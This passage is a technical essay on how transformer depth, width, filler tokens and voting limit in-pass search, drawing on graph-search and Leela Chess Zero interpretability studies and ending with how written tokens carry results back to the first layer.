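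In circuits made only of AND and OR gates, merging two turns into one provably takes many more gates. *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (2015) recounts Håstad's 1986 theorem about functions that closely resemble win-or-lose game trees. A circuit with d levels can compute such a function with a number of gates proportional to the input size, while any circuit with d − 1 levels needs exponentially many. The theorem does not cover transformers, which can also count. A transformer layer can also merge a few turns by using a lookup table. With two moves a turn, three turns lead to eight final positions, each won or lost, so the table needs 256 rows to cover every case. Five turns lead to 32 final positions and would need about four billion rows.

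If the prompt contains the whole tree, attention can pick the best or worst of a node's children in about one layer, so searching k turns ahead takes roughly k layers once the final positions have scores. Usually the prompt contains only the current position, and the network has to generate the rest. Suppose making a move takes two layers and scoring a position takes ten. Looking six turns ahead then takes 12 layers to generate the positions, ten to score them and six to carry the values back, for a total of 28 layers, which many language models have.

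Networks are not wide enough to hold every position in a deep chess search at once. Chess offers about 35 moves a turn, and *Research Re* (2024) gives totals of 53 million positions after five turns and 1.8 billion after six. If each token's vector holds one position, a million tokens are enough for only three turns, because four turns already lead to 1.5 million positions. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers could hold at most 256 boards at 256 bits each. Even with every vector full, a million tokens would cover only five turns, and the network would have to process all the boards in a vector at once.

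Good judgement about moves reduces the width much more. To prove that a position is worth at least some amount, a search needs to consider only one good move at each of the player's turns, but every reply by the opponent. Over six turns that leaves 35³, or about 43,000 final positions, which would fit. But the network must then recognise the good moves without searching for them. Alpha-beta, the standard pruning method in chess programs, uses results from branches it has already searched to skip others, which saves width but requires more steps in a row.

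### Depth-first search

Depth-first search needs much less width because it follows one branch at a time. It moves from the current node to an unvisited child, or back to the node it came from if there is none. It stops when it finds the target or has returned to the start with nothing left to try. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) works out what each additional layer contributes. In the paper's setting, the prompt lists the edges of a graph with N nodes, and the model writes down one node per forward pass, including the nodes it returns to.

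Even finding a node's only child takes a lot of capacity in a one-layer network, for the same reason as finding the city of Ana's manager. The prompt gives each edge as a source followed by a target, and when the final position reads the targets, they contain no information about their sources. Ma and Sojoudi prove that, on graphs with many edges, the number of heads times the width times the bits per number must grow as N².

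With two layers, this product needs to grow only as N log N. The first layer copies each source into the vector of its target. In the second layer, one attention head raises the score of every child of the current node and lowers the score of every node already in the written trace, so only unvisited children keep a positive score. Another head identifies the parent by comparing arrivals at the current node with departures from it. Each finished trip to a child adds one departure and one return, which cancel and leave only the first arrival, from the parent. The parent's score is lower than an unvisited child's, so the model returns to the parent only when no unvisited children remain.

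Ma and Sojoudi also proved that, with the first layer fixed by hand, an idealised form of gradient descent learns this second layer from relabelled copies of a single small graph. In their experiment, the trained layer eventually produced a valid move in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random 16-node graphs.

This two-layer network carries out depth-first search across forward passes, producing one move in each. It reads the visited nodes and the route back from the trace, which is its only record of where it has been. Since the search may enter and leave every node except the start, a complete run can take 2(N − 1) passes.

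More layers let the network search inside the pass. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can test before each move whether an unvisited child lies within 2^(k−3) edges of the target, and if so it moves there. Counting the move itself, the search reaches 1 + 2^(k−3) edges ahead, which is five edges for five layers and 129 for ten. On the path from A to I, a network with six layers can determine at A that B leads to the target, even if A also has edges to dead ends. This construction again needs attention that can read later tokens and a width proportional to N.

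The test gives only a yes or no for each child, so the model may choose a child on a longer route when a shorter one exists. Ma and Sojoudi do not claim that looking exponentially further ahead makes the whole search exponentially faster. When no child passes the test, the model falls back on ordinary depth-first search and may write out a large part of the graph before the target comes within range.

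## Can width and parallel work replace steps in a row?

A network with too few layers for a search can still do more work in each layer. Its designers can make the vectors wider, or add attention heads or experts (alternative feed-forward blocks, of which each token uses only a few). Its users can append blank tokens to the prompt, so that the network computes at more positions, or take a vote among many independent answers. These methods all add parallel operations without lengthening the chain of steps within a pass.

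### Lookup tables and game trees

With unlimited width, a network needs very few steps. The lookup tables described earlier fit any function into a circuit three levels deep, but each extra bit of input doubles the number of rows. A function of 20 bits needs about a million rows, and a function of 300 bits needs more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off in neural networks. A shallow network can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough, but for many functions the required width grows exponentially as the depth shrinks. Training such a network would also take exponentially many examples.

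Searching a game tree in parallel takes far less width than storing a table of all positions. Suppose a game has 30 possible moves each turn. As in the earlier example, assume that making a move takes two layers, scoring a position takes ten, and carrying the values back takes one layer per turn.

| Turns ahead | Final positions | Layers | Operations available per final position |
|---|---|---|---|
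| 2 | 900 | 16 | 82 million |
| 4 | 810,000 | 22 | 91,000 |
| 6 | 729 million | 28 | 100 |

The last column divides the operations that DeepSeek V3, a large open model, performs for one token among the positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that the model uses about 37 billion parameters per token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Looking six turns ahead instead of two requires only 12 more layers, which the model has, but it leaves barely enough operations per position to check each square of a chessboard once.

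Even a tree this shallow is too big for a table. Two turns lead to 900 final positions, and if each is either won or lost, a table of every combination needs 2^900 rows, or about 10^271. Two levels of AND and OR gates compute the same result with 31 gates. Width is practical here because the tree keeps a few steps in a row, which breaks the problem into small pieces.

### Wider layers, more heads and more experts

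*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how wide a transformer of fixed depth must be to solve graph tasks as the graph grows. The transformer receives one token for each of the graph's n nodes, and each token lists that node's connections.

| Task | Width at constant depth |
|---|---|
| Count each node's neighbours | about log n is enough |
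| Find two nodes with edges in both directions | about n, which is also necessary |
| Tell one cycle of n nodes from two cycles of n/2 | about n is enough |
| Count the copies of a pattern with k nodes | n^(2−1/k) is enough |
| Check that fragments of a route join into one closed tour of every edge | nearly n² is necessary, if the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture holds |

Width n² is enough for any task, because one vector can then hold the whole graph.

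A network can use width instead of depth to count the triangles in a graph of 1,000 nodes. It divides the nodes into ten groups of 100. There are at most 1,000 ways to choose three groups, so each token can count the triangles within one choice, which contains at most 300 nodes. The tokens do this in parallel, and a final step adds up the counts. The total work still grows exponentially with the size of the pattern being counted.

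The result for cycles is more surprising, because the conjecture in the previous section implies that narrower networks need about log n layers for the same task. Yehudai and colleagues avoid those layers by copying all n edges into a single vector, from which the feed-forward stage computes the answer. Their proof treats any computation on one vector as a single step, whereas a real feed-forward stage consists of two or three matrix multiplications. They sketch a similar method for deciding whether a whole graph is connected, but if TC0 ≠ L, no feed-forward stage of fixed depth and polynomial size can decide this from the vector. The extra width removes the need to pass messages between positions, but computing the answer from the edges still takes steps in a row.

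By contrast, depth is a poor substitute for width in finding two-way edges, because the difficulty is how much information must move, and extra steps in a row do little to help with that. Yehudai and colleagues proved, without relying on any conjecture, that the product of the width, the bits per number, the number of heads and the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to n. A network with half the width therefore needs about twice as many layers.

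The number of attention heads is a factor in that product, just as width is. Several heads can fetch several facts in one layer, such as Ana's manager and Ana's own home city, but fetching the manager's home city still takes a second layer.

Experts mainly add memory. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, and Kimi K2, another open model, uses about 32 billion out of a trillion. The unused parameters can store rules and patterns for other situations while adding almost no operations. This replaces steps as a lookup table does, so it works best for situations that were common in training. A new position that needs a new chain of reasoning still passes through the same number of layers.

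Yehudai and colleagues also trained transformers with about 100,000 parameters each, ranging from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40. On graphs of 100 nodes, all of them classified connectivity about equally well, and the shallow ones ran much faster. The one-layer model may have estimated connectivity from how many neighbours the nodes had, as the networks that Ye and colleagues trained did, so this result doesn't show that one layer carried out the exact algorithm.

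### Blank tokens

Blank tokens, also called padding, pause or filler tokens, give a network more places to compute without adding any information. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested them on 3SUM, where the task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero.

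Suppose a network has to decide whether any three numbers in a list of 12 add up to zero. The list has 66 pairs. If the prompt ends in a row of dots, the network can add up all the pairs in one layer, one pair at each dot. In the next layer, it can check at each dot for a third number that cancels the sum. At the final position, it then checks whether there was a match at any dot. A four-layer network learned to solve this task perfectly with dots. Without them, it did poorly on longer lists, even with five times as much training.

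The dots help because the pairs don't depend on one another. A forward pass is like a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Information moves up a row whenever it passes from one column to another, so the number of rows limits how many dependent steps the network can do in a row. Dots add only columns. A written reasoning token can carry a result from the top row back to the bottom, but a dot can't, because it is the same whatever the network has worked out.

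*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* shows how blank tokens let a fixed-depth transformer solve every problem in TC0. With n^k blank tokens, each token can stand for one way of choosing k positions in the input, so the network can test a statement about every choice at once. Checking all triples in a list of 100 items this way takes a million tokens. The network still cannot solve problems outside TC0, because a polynomial number of extra tokens makes the equivalent circuit larger but keeps its size polynomial and its depth the same. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* shows that once there are enough blank tokens, wider vectors don't expand the class of solvable problems, although more layers do.

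A trained model may not learn to use the extra room. Pfau and colleagues found that their network learned to use dots only if its training data also included worked solutions that listed the pairs in a fixed order. Solutions in which each step depended on the last did not work, because dots cannot replace such steps. Earlier tests had found no benefit from filler for Claude 2 or GPT-3.5.

Later models do benefit from filler tokens, though unevenly. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tested models ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on mathematics questions. The models had to answer immediately, with or without a count such as "1 2 3" between the question and the answer. Brauer and colleagues used dots as well as counting, on tasks that included short chains of equations.

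| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Easy competition problems | 45.2% | 51.0% | Greenblatt |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% | Greenblatt |
| GPT-4.1 | Arithmetic | 15.8% | 14.3% | Greenblatt |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% | Greenblatt |
| DeepSeek V3 | Chains of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | Brauer and colleagues |
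| Kimi K2 | Chains of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% | Brauer and colleagues |

Repeating the question worked at least as well as counting for most models. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score to 68.3%, so counting in particular probably caused the drop in the table.

The gains also level off. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 51.5% when the filler counted to 1,000 and 50.2% when it counted to 3,000. When Greenblatt let the model write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6%. The comparison shows that extra positions don't replace written reasoning, though written reasoning does more than add depth, since it also lets the model record and check results.

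Dots help even with a chain of equations, where each step depends on the one before. In a question of the kind Brauer and colleagues used, ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, and the network must find 3da − 79. It has to compute 102, then 81, then 243 and then 164. Brauer and colleagues decoded intermediate values like these from DeepSeek V3's activations, averaging over 500 questions. Without dots, the values appeared at the answer position, each in a later layer than the one before. With dots, they spread across many positions, but later values still appeared in later layers. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

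This fits the view that filler adds parallel computation but not more steps in a row. The chain was short enough for a single pass, and the extra positions may have made each step more reliable. Brauer and colleagues caution that they made the comparison by eye and on a single task. They have stronger evidence that the dots hold intermediate results. When they replaced the stored activations at the dots with those from another question, the other question's answer rose from about 236th to 15th among the model's candidates.

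*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) provides weaker evidence. It reports that extra tokens raised scores on multiple-choice tests by up to 12.4 percentage points, mostly in smaller models. Such tests depend heavily on knowledge and on how a model reads the prompt, so the gains may not come from additional computation.

### Many short answers or one long one

Voting adds parallel work outside the network and turns a small advantage over guessing into a large one. If independent answers to a yes-or-no question are each right 60% of the time, the majority answer among 101 is right about 98% of the time. Voting doesn't help if each answer is right only 50% of the time.

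In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where short chains of thought do barely better than guessing, which leaves voting little advantage to amplify. They used graphs made of two identical, separate parts. The model receives a starting node and two targets, one in each part, and has to decide which target is connected to the start. If TC0 ≠ L, a vote among polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than guessing, because a fixed number of passes in a row has constant depth and the vote adds only one threshold gate. A single chain of polynomial length can solve the task by searching the graph.

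To compare longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues assumed that each step of reasoning reveals the neighbours of one node. If each part of the graph is a path of L edges, L − 1 steps are always enough. With (L − 2)/2 steps or fewer, each vote has exactly a one-half chance of being right.

Mirtaheri and colleagues use a "bridge" graph in which a short answer is possible but unlikely. The start and the target lie at opposite ends of a row of d stretches. Each stretch offers a short route of l edges and a long one of 2l, and the two look alike at the junction. A chain that picks at random needs 1.5l steps per stretch on average. To finish in noticeably fewer steps, it has to take the short route at unusually many junctions, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of votes needed therefore grows exponentially with d, while one chain with slightly more than 2ld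 steps nearly always succeeds. Their proof covers only models that explore outwards from the start, and they acknowledge that the assumption about reasoning steps is a simplification.

Their experiments supported it. They trained four-layer networks on bridge graphs with dead ends added. In the graph of depth five, a random explorer has a 1 in 768 chance of following the shortest path. The network trained to write only shortest paths produced a valid path in 0.0% of tests, and one trained to write direct paths of any length did so in 11.2%. The network trained to write out a whole depth-first search, including wrong turns, produced a valid path in every test. If each short chain had a 1 in 768 chance of being valid, about 1,770 chains would be needed for a 90% chance of at least one valid path, and a checker would still have to pick it out.

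Three language models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on a smaller bridge graph. They needed roughly a thousand tokens of reasoning to do better than chance, and voting helped little below that length. Once the chains were long enough, spending additional tokens on more votes helped more than making the chains even longer. Liu and colleagues also cite Aggarwal and Welleck, who found that longer reasoning beat majority voting across four mathematics benchmarks when both used the same number of tokens.

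### Are some problems inherently serial?

Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC, the class of problems that parallel circuits can solve quickly. Nobody has proved that some problem with a fast program is inherently serial, because that would prove P ≠ NC, which most theorists believe but is still an open question. The natural candidates for such problems are the P-complete problems.

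One example is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so eight rules define the system. Yet predicting a cell's value many updates later is P-complete. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about predicting the motion of many colliding bodies. They also prove that in certain Markov decision processes, carrying out even an approximately optimal policy requires serial computation.

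Such a chain is hard to break up because so much information passes from one step to the next. Take 1,000 updates of a ring of 20 cells, which has about a million possible states. A computer could divide the updates into ten stretches of 100, run every stretch from all million starting states at once, and then link the ten runs whose end and start states match. This reduces the chain from 1,000 steps to about 110 but takes a million times as much work. A ring of 300 cells has about 10^90 states, far too many for this method. Nobody knows a shortcut for Rule 110 like the one for addition.

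One argument that parallelism is enough in practice is that much useful search lies inside NC. Path doubling handles reachability, and game trees are wide but shallow. Many tasks also tolerate an approximate answer. If a planner values each reward 10% less for every step of delay, everything beyond 50 steps carries only about 0.5% of the total weight, so the planner can ignore those later steps and still plan nearly as well, even if the exact problem is P-complete. Liu and colleagues accept that parallel methods may handle most ordinary cases. They also point out that for problems harder than P, the total amount of work is a bigger obstacle than the number of steps in a row. The brain, with billions of slow neurons working at once, shows how far parallel processing can go.

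The case against replacing depth with width rests partly on experiments in which deeper networks outperformed wider ones. Liu and colleagues cite one in which networks learned to control a simulated humanoid body, and eight layers of width 256 did better than four layers of width 4,096. Liu and colleagues also argue that mathematical questions are inherently serial because their steps form a circuit of arithmetic operations. This argument is less convincing for the school word problems they discuss, which have only a few steps. Those steps could fit into 60 layers, so P-completeness can't explain why longer written reasoning helps with these problems.

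The argument is stronger for tasks where each step depends on many details of the one before and a rough answer is useless, such as working out the exact state of a program after thousands of instructions. Widening a network isn't enough to let it make a plan that depends on such a calculation in one pass, unless it learned a shortcut during training.

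## Search found inside trained networks

Researchers have investigated whether training produces networks that search within a single pass by training small transformers to find paths in graphs and by examining the inside of a strong chess network. For each network, the useful comparison is between its number of layers and the number of future steps that affect its choice.

### Probing and patching

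Most of this work relies on two methods. The first is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations at one point in a network, such as which node comes three steps later on a path. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that fact or something close to it. But the network may not use the fact, and a powerful probe could compute it from activations that only describe the input. Researchers therefore compare probes with baselines, such as the same probe trained on a network with random weights.

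Patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, such as the position of one chess piece. They repeat the first run but replace the activations at one chosen place with those from the second. If the output changes, it depended on something stored there. A related method, ablation, sets some activations or attention weights to zero. Neither method shows what the information means. A chess square might matter because the network has simulated a move to it, or because the square belongs to a familiar pattern of attack.

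### Paths in small graphs

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case, a six-layer transformer trained to find paths through trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the edges in scrambled order, followed by a goal and the root, and the network writes the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The hard part is each fork, where the network has to work out in one pass which child leads to the goal.

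The network works backwards from the goal. The first layer copies each edge's source into the vector of its target, and each later layer climbs one edge towards the root, so six layers climb five edges. On the path from A to I, the final position would hold I after the first layer, then H, G, F, E and D after the next five. It would not reach B, the node the network has to write next.

For such paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time, using positions in the prompt whose content it no longer needs. Once the final position has reached F, for example, it can copy in the already computed path from F to C instead of climbing it step by step. If this still isn't enough, the network favours child nodes that have children of their own, a rule of thumb that looks only one edge ahead.

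Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climbing method with causal scrubbing, a stricter form of patching. If the network uses this method, the attention output of layer 4 should depend only on which node lies three edges above the goal. Replacing that output with one from a different tree that has the same node in that place should therefore not change the answer. For paths of up to five edges, such swaps barely affected the network's performance. Patching the stretches stored at other positions had no effect for goals up to four edges away, little effect at five and a clear effect beyond that, as the five-edge limit predicts.

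These tests make it hard to explain the network's success by memorised patterns. But the method hardly counts as search, if search means comparing candidates, because every node in a tree has only one parent, so there is only one path back from the goal.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov and colleagues, 2024) uses graphs that fork in both directions. The networks receive a graph with one-way edges and no cycles, along with a start and a goal, and must name the next node on a path between them. The difficulty of a graph is its lookahead, roughly the number of steps the network has to search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

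A six-layer network trained on random graphs did badly even at a lookahead of five, because most random graphs have a lookahead of one or two and larger values become exponentially rarer. Saparov and colleagues then built a "balanced" training set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common. They added decoy nodes and edges so that simple cues, such as how many edges a node has, would not reveal the answer. A network of the same size trained on this set was almost perfect at every lookahead, including on the ordinary random graphs.

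To see how it did this, they changed attention weights one at a time, recorded which changes affected the answer, and traced the important ones back to the nodes in the prompt. They found path merging, the method of joining stretches described earlier, in almost all the examples they analysed. They rarely found it when they ran the same analysis on an untrained network.

A lookahead of 20 is more than three steps per layer. Five doublings cover 32 edges, so only the size of the prompt kept the lookahead from being higher. However, the trained network merges less efficiently than it could, often joining shorter stretches than the longest ones available, because its training never required more. When Saparov and colleagues trained a network only on lookaheads up to 12, it could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing higher.

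A network's reach does not by itself prove that it searches. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to write shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes, where a path can have nine edges. It was right on 99.42% of test cases, all from graphs it had not seen. They found no sign of an efficient search, although the result looks like one because two layers of the tripling method would also reach nine edges.

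Instead, the first layer gives every edge a location in an abstract space, where edges that are close together in the graph are mostly close together too. These locations closely match coordinates computed from a matrix of the graph's connections. The second layer attends to the edges at the current node and those at the target, and the network then takes the edge from the current node that lies nearest to the target in this space. Cohen and colleagues wrote an ordinary program that picks edges in this way, and it scored 99.32%.

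The explanation also predicted that networks that were too narrow would fail. A ten-node graph can have 45 edges, so the network should need vectors with at least 45 numbers to place them all. Networks of width 64 or more learned the task, while one of width 32 learned it only when the graphs had fewer edges. This network does compare candidates, but only one edge ahead, using a learned estimate of the remaining distance.

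### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Jenner and colleagues removed the tree search and studied only the part of the network that proposes moves. This part has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and treats each of the 64 squares as a token. With one forward pass per move, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

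Most positions don't require looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move, then removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong. The remaining 22,500 or so include the knight sacrifice that leads to checkmate by a rook. In these studies a "move" is one player's turn, so the knight's sacrifice is the first move, the pawn's capture is the second and the rook's checkmate is the third.

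For patching, they made a small change to each position that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends had by far the largest effect. On average, it lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. The most influential unrelated square had less than a third of that effect.

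One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight that links these two squares to zero substantially reduced the correct move's probability, for instance from 50% to 18%, in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe given the first move's destination predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy of Leela.

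Leela may instead have learned to recognize this kind of sacrifice. If it recognized a pattern that includes an exposed king, a knight check and a rook with a free path, the rook's destination would be important even if Leela compared no outcomes. Its training also makes this plausible, because it learned from the results of tree searches by an earlier version and could have learned their conclusions. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead along a single line, and did not test whether it compares several.

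*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied that question in the same network. It found information about the fifth move and the seventh, which is six turns after the move Leela has to choose. The probe for the seventh move was inaccurate, but still better than on a random network. Looking six turns ahead works out to one turn for every two or three layers. The earlier example of an exhaustive search to that distance needed 28 layers, so under the same assumptions Leela could follow only a few promising lines that far.

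Cruz also selected 609 puzzles with two good continuations that Leela favoured almost equally. Patching the third-move square of one continuation often made Leela more likely to start the other. This would be expected if the value of each line depended on its later moves and the network compared the two lines. But two recognised patterns competing for the output could have the same effect, and Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from "sophisticated pattern matching".

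Some of Cruz's results favour recognition. The effects were strong when the opponent recaptured on the square where the player had just moved, and weak when the opponent's reply and the player's next move ended on the same square. A general procedure for playing out moves should not depend so much on the pattern of captures. However, the attention heads responded to the same pattern whether it occurred at the start of a line or several turns later, which suggests something more general than memorised positions.

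Probing and patching can give different results, as they did for the opponent's moves. Probes could read the second and fourth moves from Leela's activations, but patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves. The network may use the opponent's moves in a more distributed way, or it may represent them without relying on them.

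Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a newer version of Leela in more detail. They replaced its layers with approximations made of many separate features, only a few of which are active at once, and traced which features contribute to each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel, as they would if the network assessed several candidates side by side. But many features correspond to tactical patterns recognisable to a chess player. One responds to squares from which the opposing queen threatens checkmate on the next move. It appears as early as layer 1, so the network has few steps in which to play moves out before then.

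In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, White can give checkmate immediately with the queen. Leela gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced this ranking to features that put too much weight on a defensive duty of one of White's pawns. A procedure that compared the results of the two moves would have ranked checkmate higher, regardless of that duty.

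Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of similar failures in Leela, the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They fed the activations from each layer directly into Leela's output stage, which shows the move it would choose if it stopped at that layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer gave the correct move but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those require only two moves from the player.

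Look-ahead still worked in these "forgotten" puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests, the third move's square was again unusually important, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. But the late layers shifted towards safer play. When the researchers altered the activations to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

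So Leela can represent a winning continuation, and use it to some extent, while a general bias toward safe moves determines what it plays. A textbook search would choose the line with the best result, whereas in Leela, look-ahead appears to be one of several influences on each move's score.

### How to tell search from recognition

Better baselines can rule out the simplest version of the recognition account, in which the probe itself predicts the moves. A random network is a weak baseline, because a trained one may represent the position in a way that makes the third move easy to guess. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) used a stricter baseline to test a 32-block image generator that had learned to draw the best move on a picture of a chessboard. Probes on the network's activations predicted the opponent's reply and the player's next move better than probes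 that received the board and the correct first move. Such generators refine a picture over repeated runs, but the probes could already read the future moves in the first run. The network must therefore compute something about the continuation that is not obvious from the position, though it could still do so by recognising a whole sequence at once.

The relation between depth and reach is more informative. If a network extends its paths layer by layer, its accuracy should collapse beyond a distance set by its number of layers, whereas a network that relies on recognition should fail on unfamiliar cases of any length. Ye and colleagues found such a limit in their simplified transformers. Those with two layers were reliable for nodes up to nine edges apart, and those with three layers for nodes up to 27 apart, but not beyond. Researchers could run a similar test in chess by training versions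 of Leela with different depths and measuring whether the deeper ones look further ahead in positions that match no common tactical pattern.

The most direct evidence for search would come from changing the network's assessment of one continuation without changing the board. Researchers would have to find where Leela stores the outcome of a continuation it has rejected and change that outcome from a loss to a win. If the network compares outcomes, it should switch to the first move of that continuation, and this should work for continuations picked at random. Cruz's experiment with two continuations comes closest, but patching a square changes everything stored there, including any pattern the square belongs to.

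Trained networks may well combine recognition and search, perhaps using recognition to suggest a few moves and a short look-ahead to check them. Ma and Sojoudi make a similar distinction between their own construction, which searches exactly up to a fixed distance, and large trained models, which appear to search approximately using heuristics.

### Searches that networks fail to learn

In several of these experiments, a network failed at a search that it had enough layers to perform. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, with 14 runs for each size. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero, although eight layers could cover 256 edges if each one doubled the distance searched. They then kept the graphs at 31 nodes and trained larger networks, which reached a partial solution sooner but did not need less training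 to find the full one.

When Saparov and colleagues trained networks to write out a depth-first search one node at a time, three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that they saved none overall.

The two-layer networks of Ye and colleagues also had enough depth for their task, but they counted neighbours instead of joining paths. Adding layers did not help. Ye and colleagues blamed the original failure on training distances that were too long, but that can't explain this result, because a third layer raises the limit to 27 edges, more than any 20-node graph requires.

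Another of their experiments suggests why. A one-layer network, whose limit is three edges, did best when its training graphs included distances of three but none longer. If the longest distance was two, the network didn't learn to go further. If it was four, the network had trouble learning the method at all, although a few distances over the limit did no harm. Extra layers are therefore useful only if the training data contains problems that need them.

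Width helps if it makes a good shortcut possible. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) trained networks with widths from 32 to 1,024. On grid-shaped graphs, wider networks were better at deciding whether one node leads to another, until they were nearly perfect on new cases. On graphs made of separate chains, they learned the training examples but improved no further on new ones. Separate chains have no simple layout, but a node in a grid has a location given by its row and column, so a network can compare locations instead of following edges, much as the shortest-path network of Cohen and colleagues does.

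*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) examined how the failure arises during training. Small transformers learned to plan three steps ahead without writing anything down, for most numbers of branches. With more steps, or many more branches, their performance soon fell to almost nothing. In successful training, the networks first learned a local rule of thumb and then the complete method. When the plans were too long, they learned only the rule of thumb. The paper attributes this to a limit on what training can discover, and the failures with many branches to a limit on capacity.

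A likely reason is that a partly correct search does little to improve predictions during training. A network that joins two stretches of a path correctly but makes a mistake at the third may choose no better than one that guesses, while counting neighbours or judging rough distances improves predictions at once. Saparov and colleagues conclude that making transformers larger will not lead to robust search under standard training. But their networks were tiny, some only 16 numbers wide, and they say that much larger models or gradually increasing the difficulty during training could change the result.

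## How information moves between positions, and what written tokens add

A language model makes one forward pass for every token it writes, and each pass can use results from earlier passes. If a search could continue from one pass to the next, the depth limit on a single pass would hardly matter. Whether a search can continue this way depends on the layer at which the new pass can first access the earlier results.

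### Layers and positions as a grid

In the grid described earlier, each column is a token and each row is a layer, with layer 1 at the bottom. Each cell is the vector that one layer computes at one position. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes how information can move through such a grid. Information moves up from layer to layer and to the right through attention, but it cannot move left, and nothing inside the network carries it down.

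Every move to the right also goes up a row. Suppose that layer 2 of a four-layer network works out a useful fact at the second of four positions. Only some cells can then use it:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Layer 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Layer 2 | no | source | no | no |
| Layer 1 | no | no | no | no |

A path through the grid can therefore cross each layer only once. With 60 layers, a text of 10,000 tokens fills 600,000 cells, but the longest chain contains only 60 of them, the same as for a text of ten tokens. A longer text does add slightly to the number of elementary operations in the chain, because attention has more terms to add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put its length in operations on the order of L(log T + log D) for L layers, T tokens and vectors of D numbers, so doubling the text adds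 at most a few operations per layer.

Each new token adds one column to the grid, and the model does not recompute the earlier columns. For attention, each layer turns the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much the second position's value contributes to the first. Since no position can use later ones, a token's keys and values stay the same however the text continues, so the software stores them. The cells in the new column then use the stored keys and values of all the earlier columns.

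This reuse saves a lot of work, and it can look like extra depth. At layer 40 of a new column, the model can use a result that took 39 layers to compute a thousand tokens earlier, but it then has only layers 40 to 60 to build on it. Layer 1 of the new column can use only the tokens and their positions.

### Seventeen bits back to the first layer

Information from later layers can return to layer 1 only through the text. After the last layer, the model picks a token, which becomes the input to layer 1 at the next position. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of a result to zero. In a 60-layer model, a result that took all 60 layers can then pass through another 60, and over 1,000 written tokens the longest chain of computation grows to 60,000 layers.

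However, each token carries very little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 conveys at most log₂ 130,000, or about 17 bits. The vector used to choose it, if it has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, holds 65,536 bits, which would take nearly 3,900 tokens to write out. Most tokens in fluent text carry less than 17 bits, because the words before them make them partly predictable.

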